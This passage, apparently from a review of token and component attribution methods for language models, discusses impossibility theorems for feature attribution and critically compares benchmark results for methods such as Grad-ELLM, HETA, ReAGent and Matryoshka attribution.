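Tests like these look for faults in particular methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, instead proved a limit for a whole class of methods, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. The theorem has these premises:

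- The method is complete, as integrated gradients is.
- The method is linear in the following sense. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- The question concerns small changes around the real input, and the reference lies outside that region.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the real input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

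Suppose that a user wants to decide from a feature's score whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. The theorem implies that, in the worst case,

share of rising cases recognised + share of falling cases recognised ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the score can guarantee a better result than guessing.

An example with a single input shows why. The real input is 2 and the reference is 0. Model A is f(x) = x/2, which rises everywhere and equals 1 at the real input. Model B rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.25 at x = 1.5 and then falls by 0.5 per unit, so it also equals 1 at x = 2. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both models. But increasing x slightly from 2 raises A's output and lowers B's, and the score can't show this difference. With several inputs, linearity lets the proof treat one feature in the same way.

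The score in this example correctly measures the change from 0 to 2, but the user asked about the change from 2 to slightly more than 2. The plain gradient, which is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, gives the correct answer to that question for small enough changes.

The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on networks trained on tables and images, though not text. Using SHAP or integrated gradients was close to guessing, both for deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and for finding features the model ignored. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model to altered inputs) could do better on simple tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

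For "The keys to the cabinet", the theorem implies that a score for "keys" relative to a zero vector does not reliably predict what would happen with "key". One solution is to choose a reference that matches the question. If the path runs from "The key to the cabinet" to "The keys to the cabinet", completeness gives "keys" a score exactly equal to the difference in the lead between the two sentences. Running the model on both sentences would give the same number. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend stating the task and then querying the model directly.

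### Rankings that change between training runs

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit, with a proof checked in Lean. They consider a whole class of trained models and ask for one ranking of features with three properties:

- It is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution in a model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
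- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with scores that sum to a total.

The main premise is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j has the higher attribution in some model in the class and k has it in another. A complete ranking must choose an order, say j above k. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, so it isn't faithful to the model in which k has the higher attribution.

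Caraker and colleagues illustrate this with a lending model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining the model from a different random start can change which of the two appears more important. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68 percent showed this instability. They recommend averaging attributions over many trained models and reporting ties between features that are equally important on average.

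The theorem does not apply to explanations of one fixed model. Its main premise fails there because a single model can't score "keys" both higher and lower than "cabinet". Sorting the words by their scores then satisfies all three properties, unless there are ties. Caraker and colleagues themselves distinguish what one model learned from what models of its kind tend to learn.

Their definition of "faithful" is also weaker than the one used for attribution maps. It requires the ranking to match the attributions but doesn't require the attributions to reflect what the model relied on. A method that gave each model's features arbitrary fixed scores could meet it.

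The result does matter when someone applies a map of one model to another. In "These keys to the cabinet", both "these" and "keys" mark the subject as plural, and they almost always agree in number. One training run might produce a model that relies on "these", and another might produce an equally accurate model that relies on "keys". A faithful map of either model would be wrong about the other. Averaging the two maps might give the words equal scores, which would describe the training process reasonably well but wouldn't describe either model.

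## What measured comparisons have found

Two papers from 2026 report conflicting results for ReAGent, a method that replaces words with a second model's suggestions and measures how the prediction changes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* describes ReAGent as consistently the second-best method. In Huang and Chan's experiments, ReAGent did worse on average than random scores on one of the two main measures for Llama. Both papers tested left-to-right models, used two of the same datasets and relied on measures based on partial masking, so much of the conflict probably comes from experimental details.

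### Corrected soft tests on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In three of their datasets, the model chooses a label for a film review (IMDb and SST-2) or answers a yes-or-no question (BoolQ). In the other two, it writes longer text, either explaining why characters in short stories act as they do (TellMeWhy) or continuing a biography (WikiBio). The tests keep the same expected share of the text for every method.

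The table shows the area under each curve, averaged over the five datasets. Higher is better throughout.

| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Plain gradients | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
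| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

Every method beat random scores on sufficiency. Apart from ReAGent, the methods scored within 0.02 of each other on both models, and random scores were at least 0.06 below them. The test separates real maps from random ones on average, but it hardly separates one method from another.

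On SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept about 50 to 65 percent of the words. A map that ranked the few decisive words highest should do well even when the test keeps only 10 or 20 percent. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need more context to do the task at all, or that the maps may rank their top words in the wrong order. Their results don't show which explanation is right.

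Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but both results depend on the BoolQ dataset. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would average 0.550 on Llama and come fourth, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). On Mistral, it would come second with 0.526, behind Value Zeroing with 0.528.

The pattern is the same on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where Grad-ELLM led attention by 0.420 to 0.416, but attention would lead by 0.402 to 0.392 without BoolQ. Dropping a dataset after seeing the results isn't a fair way to pick a winner, but a lead that depends on one dataset in five is weak evidence about other tasks, especially since Huang and Chan used these same measures to choose Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each dataset.

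Random scores also matched or beat attribution methods in some comprehensiveness tests. On Mistral they equalled integrated gradients, and on SST-2 they beat all eight methods. On the 70B model they beat integrated gradients, input times gradient and DeepLIFT. One possible reason is that removing scattered words can damage a sentence enough to change the next-word distribution a lot, even if those words had little to do with the label.

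When the tests reused the original attention weights, Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine on Llama for both measures, and Value Zeroing ranked first on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM still ranked first on comprehensiveness on Mistral, but this time SST-2 dominated the average. Random scores reached 1.031 on SST-2, while no method exceeded 0.825 on any other dataset.

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion tests on the three labelling tasks. They removed 5 percent of the tokens at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and recorded how often the label flipped. Averaged over the steps, the flip rates on Llama were 0.286 for Value Zeroing, 0.276 for attention, 0.269 for Grad-ELLM, 0.245 for integrated gradients and 0.231 for random scores. On Mistral, attention had the highest rate, 0.302.

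On the long IMDb reviews, integrated gradients did worse than random scores on both models, but it used only 16 steps, so part of the failure may be numerical. When the test added words back instead, the best methods were DeepLIFT on Llama and plain gradients on Mistral. Grad-ELLM did worse on this test than every other method except ReAGent.

### A story joined to a science passage

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports a much larger lead. Part of the evidence comes from a new dataset of 2,000 texts, each of which joins a passage from a story summary to a science passage and ends with a question about the science. In the paper's example, a woman returns to her village after a winter storm, the next sentence states that photosynthesis occurs mainly in a plant's leaves, and the question asks where photosynthesis takes place. The attribution map for the first token of the model's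 answer should give the science passage higher scores than the story.

Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, marked the tokens in the science passage that a reader needs to answer the question. Only tokens that both models marked count as evidence. As a check, two human experts labelled 200 of the texts. About 93 percent of the tokens that both models marked were correct by the experts' standard, and the models found about 88 percent of the tokens that the experts marked.

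The labels therefore seem to be a good record of what a reader needs, which may differ from what the tested model used. If a model knows about leaves from its training, a faithful map could give the passage a low score. The order of the passages also affects the results. The evidence always comes after the story, closer to the question, so a method that simply favours recent words scores well. Attention rollout is at a disadvantage because it favours early tokens in left-to-right models.

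The evidence score, which the paper calls Dependent Sentence Attribution, first rescales each map so that its scores sum to 1. Then

evidence score = sum of scores on the evidence tokens − sum of scores on the story tokens

If a map puts 0.6 on the evidence, 0.1 on the story and 0.3 elsewhere, its evidence score is 0.5. HETA never gives a token a negative score, so it cannot get more than 1, and it gets 1 only if all the attribution is on the evidence. The paper reports these averages:

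| Method | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 |
| ReAGent | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.41 |

All of HETA's averages are above the maximum, so they must come from a different formula or scale. The paper's main text defines the evidence tokens as those with high importance in the map itself, while the appendix defines them as those that the two language models marked. HETA's score of 5.10 is impossible under either definition. The order of the methods may still be right, but the numbers don't show how much of each map fell on the evidence.

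The paper's other main results use Soft-NC and Soft-NS, without the correction for how many words a map keeps. One dataset, LongRA, puts distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". On LongRA with GPT-J, HETA had a Soft-NC score of 10.3, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients and 1.68 for ReAGent. Integrated gradients also beat ReAGent on the other two datasets, and a different method came second on each dataset, which contradicts the paper's description of ReAGent as second.

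Another oddity in the Llama results is that four methods each have the same Soft-NC, to two decimal places, on all three datasets. Attention rollout, for example, has −1.48 each time. This is unlikely to happen by chance on three unrelated datasets, so the table probably contains an error.

HETA's tables have Soft-NS values from −0.22 to 2.60, but the formula allows only values from 0 to 1. The reported values are probably on Zhao and Shan's logarithmic scale, where a negative value means that a method did worse than random. HETA's developers cite Zhao and Shan for the measures they use, which supports this reading.

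The logarithmic scale explains the negative values, but it makes the size of HETA's lead hard to believe. If the logarithms are natural, a Soft-NC of 10.3 means that HETA's result was about 30,000 times the random one. In Huang and Chan's uncorrected test on film reviews, the best method reached only 2.6 times the random result.

HETA's lead is much smaller in the same paper's ordinary removal tests. On GPT-J and LongRA, the AOPC for deletion was 0.60 for HETA, 0.59 for a method called GiLOT, 0.57 for ReAGent and 0.52 for integrated gradients. The tests also include a measure described as the area under the probability curve when the most important tokens are removed first, with higher marked as better. By that description, lower should be better and HETA's 44.0 would be the worst result, so the paper presumably reports the drop in probability instead.

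The HETA paper also replaced the internal contributions of individual tokens with those from another run and measured how far the target word's log-probability fell. On GPT-J, the rank correlation between these effects and the attribution scores was 0.78 for HETA, 0.49 for attention rollout and 0.41 for gradients. A ranking derived from interventions alone reached 0.62, which is surprisingly low because the test also measures interventions, unless the two interventions were quite different.

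### Maps that train another model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared attribution methods without proposing one of their own. They used attribution maps from trained translation models to guide a new model, reasoning that a map with real information about the translation should help the new model learn. They trained the new model on 220,000 sentence pairs for each language pair. For every sentence, the map changed the attention scores in the encoder, which reads the source text.

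Multiplying the attention scores by the map worked best. The table shows the resulting gains in BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The maps came from Marian-MT, a translation model with 74 million parameters. When translating into English without maps, the new model scored 25.8 for German, 27.0 for French and 40.7 for Arabic.

| Source of the map | German | French | Arabic |
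|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +20.0 | +28.8 | +25.6 |
| Value Zeroing | +19.9 | +27.1 | +27.9 |
| Input times gradient, last encoder layer | +11.8 | +15.1 | +16.7 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.6 | +13.1 | +13.4 |
| DeepLIFT | +8.3 | +10.7 | +13.4 |
| Plain gradients | +8.0 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| Input times gradient, embeddings | +7.9 | +10.6 | +13.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | +3.3 | +6.5 | +7.3 |

Random maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points, so the gains don't come from adding arbitrary numbers. However, Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the reference translation, and the new model received them during testing as well. Each map has a column for every token of the correct translation, showing which source words it goes with. The new model could use this to infer the correct translation. A method may therefore do well because its maps contain more information about that translation, whether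 or not they describe how the original model works.

A repeat of the experiment used the original model's own translations as the targets, which comes closer to testing whether the maps explain that model. The methods ranked in a similar order. For Arabic, Value Zeroing gained 23.3 points, attention 22.2 and integrated gradients 13.0. However, the maps still contained information about the target translations.

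The ranking also depended on where in the model the maps were added. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues added them to the cross-attention, which links each word of the translation to the source, attention maps lowered BLEU in all three languages, by 0.2, 7.2 and 14.5 points. Integrated gradients raised it by 2.6 for German and 4.7 for French but lowered it by 11.2 for Arabic. The researchers suspect that a fixed map interferes with the translation once it departs from the reference.

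The most helpful maps were also the easiest for another transformer to reproduce. Across methods, translation results correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with how accurately that transformer recovered the three highest-scored source tokens for each target token. Such a test clearly favors attention maps. Attention in a translation model also tends to link words with their translations, which is what the new model has to learn.

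The choice of layer mattered more here than the choice between integrated gradients and input times gradient. The two rows for input times gradient use the same formula at different layers, and they differ by 3.9 points for German. Integrated gradients beat input times gradient at the embeddings by only 1.7 points.

### Attribution to components

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, score the parts of a model instead of the words in its input. The parts can be attention heads, feed-forward blocks or single neurons. The test needs pairs of inputs with different answers, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". It keeps the k highest-scored parts as they are for the first input and gives all other parts the values they have for the second. Then

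faithfulness(k) = [lead(k) − lead(0)] / [lead(all) − lead(0)]

Here lead(k) is the lead of "are" over "is" with k parts kept. Suppose the lead is 4 with every part kept, −4 with none, and 2 with the top 1 percent. Faithfulness at 1 percent is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

Matryoshka attribution learns its scores by training. At each step it draws a random k, softly replaces all but the k highest-scoring parts, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient at the first training step is a version of input times gradient, and that one step of training gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Further training can correct the errors of both methods.

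On a public benchmark with 12 combinations of task and model, the method's area under the faithfulness curve averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. Values above 1 are possible because a subset of the model's parts can produce a larger lead than the whole model. The benchmark's organisers keep the test examples secret, so this result is stronger evidence than most results that developers report about their own methods. But part of the gap between the two entries comes from the method's design, since it is trained on nearly the same objective that the benchmark measures.

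On a second measure, which gives higher scores to small sets of parts that preserve the model's preferred answer, integrated gradients was much closer and sometimes slightly better. The weaker gradient methods agreed fairly well with the learned ranking on attention heads and disagreed with it mainly on feed-forward blocks. The stronger methods, including AttnLRP, produced rankings similar to the learned one.

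Arora and colleagues added four subject-verb agreement tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B. Their main results average these with arithmetic and other tasks, so those results don't show which method is best for agreement alone.

It is also unclear how far any of these results apply to scores for words. A score for an attention head doesn't identify the word that the head drew on, although in the added tasks a neuron gets a separate score at each token. The scores are also learned from a whole dataset, so they may describe how a model usually handles agreement, but they cannot explain why it produced "are" in a particular sentence. They also come from comparing the input with another real sentence, whereas most word-level maps compare it with zeros or mask tokens.

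The finding about feed-forward blocks is the most likely to apply to word scores. Gradients for words pass back through the same blocks, so if the gradient is a poor estimate of a block's effect, the word scores will probably be inaccurate as well.

### Why the rankings conflict

The disagreement about ReAGent is clearest on TellMeWhy. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports a Soft-NC of 1.28 for ReAGent and 0.13 for integrated gradients. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, Huang and Chan found a corrected comprehensiveness of 0.542 for ReAGent, the lowest of the methods they compared, and 0.693 for integrated gradients. Only the second comparison corrects for the number of words kept. Huang and Chan also ran a reduced version of ReAGent, with at most 32 replacement steps, to save time. Either of these differences, or the difference in model size,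 could explain the reversed order.

The same name also refers to different calculations in different papers. "Attention" means the last layer's weights in one of these comparisons, an average over all layers and heads in another, and rollout in a third. In most papers, researchers tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, which they often run with default settings.

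What a test measures matters at least as much. The soft tests don't penalise a method for giving the same map to "are" and "is", which favours attention and Value Zeroing. Value Zeroing also has an advantage in removal tests because it works by removing information. Huang and Chan themselves note that it should in theory be the best possible method for a deletion test that measures changes in probability.

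### What recurs and what rests on one group

Choices within a method can matter as much as the method itself. This is the best-supported finding across groups, and it doesn't depend on one favoured method performing best. Zaman and Belinkov found it for how a vector is converted to a score, Enguehard for the reference input, Nourbakhsh and colleagues for the layer, and Huang and Chan for the treatment of attention.

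There is also fairly broad evidence that maps contain some information about the model. Real maps did better than random ones on sufficiency for three models here, and for most target words in Nguyen's deletion and insertion tests. But the advantage is often small, and it disappeared in about a third of Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests.

Relevance propagation has done better than plain gradients on Llama models in several tests, most of them run by its developers. The strong results for AttnLRP on components are more credible because they come from an outside group. Another outside group (You, Zeng and colleagues) found AttnLRP weaker than simpler rules on short reviews with BERT, so the advantage may not extend to masked models. Value Zeroing and raw attention also have good results from researchers who didn't invent them, though on tests that suit these methods.

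The evidence for the large leads of HETA, Grad-ELLM, FlashTrace and Jacobian Scopes comes mainly from their developers' own experiments. Such leads don't always last. For example, Discretized Integrated Gradients lost its lead when Enguehard changed the reference input.

The table below gives the times Huang and Chan measured for one IMDb review on Llama-3.1-8B. For methods they did not time, it gives the amount of computation.

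| Method | Cost | What it holds fixed | Measured record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.31 s | Everything; it only reads the weights | Good in deletion and translation tests; below random at finding the decisive word in BERT |
| Value Zeroing | 45.2 s | Attention weights in the altered layer | At or near the top in deletion and translation tests by outside groups |
| Input times gradient | 0.63 s | Ineligible tokens | Level with the best on sufficiency; at chance for finding subjects on GPT-2 small |
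| Integrated gradients | 6.45 s with 16 steps | Ineligible tokens, and expert routing if the user chooses | Depends heavily on the reference; good at finding small sets of components |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | Attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor | Better than plain gradients on Llama 2; better than AttnLRP on GPT-2 small |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | Not the attention weights, which also receive credit | Best on Llama in its developers' tests; strong on components in an outside test |
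| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 s | Attention, in the form of rescaled similarities | First on comprehensiveness, but not without BoolQ; developers' tests only |
| HETA | 1 masked run and several second-derivative calculations per token | Nothing in the masking step | Very large lead in its developers' tests, with values outside the stated range |
| Matryoshka attribution | Thousands of training steps per task | The model's parameters | First on a benchmark with secret test examples; scores components, not words |
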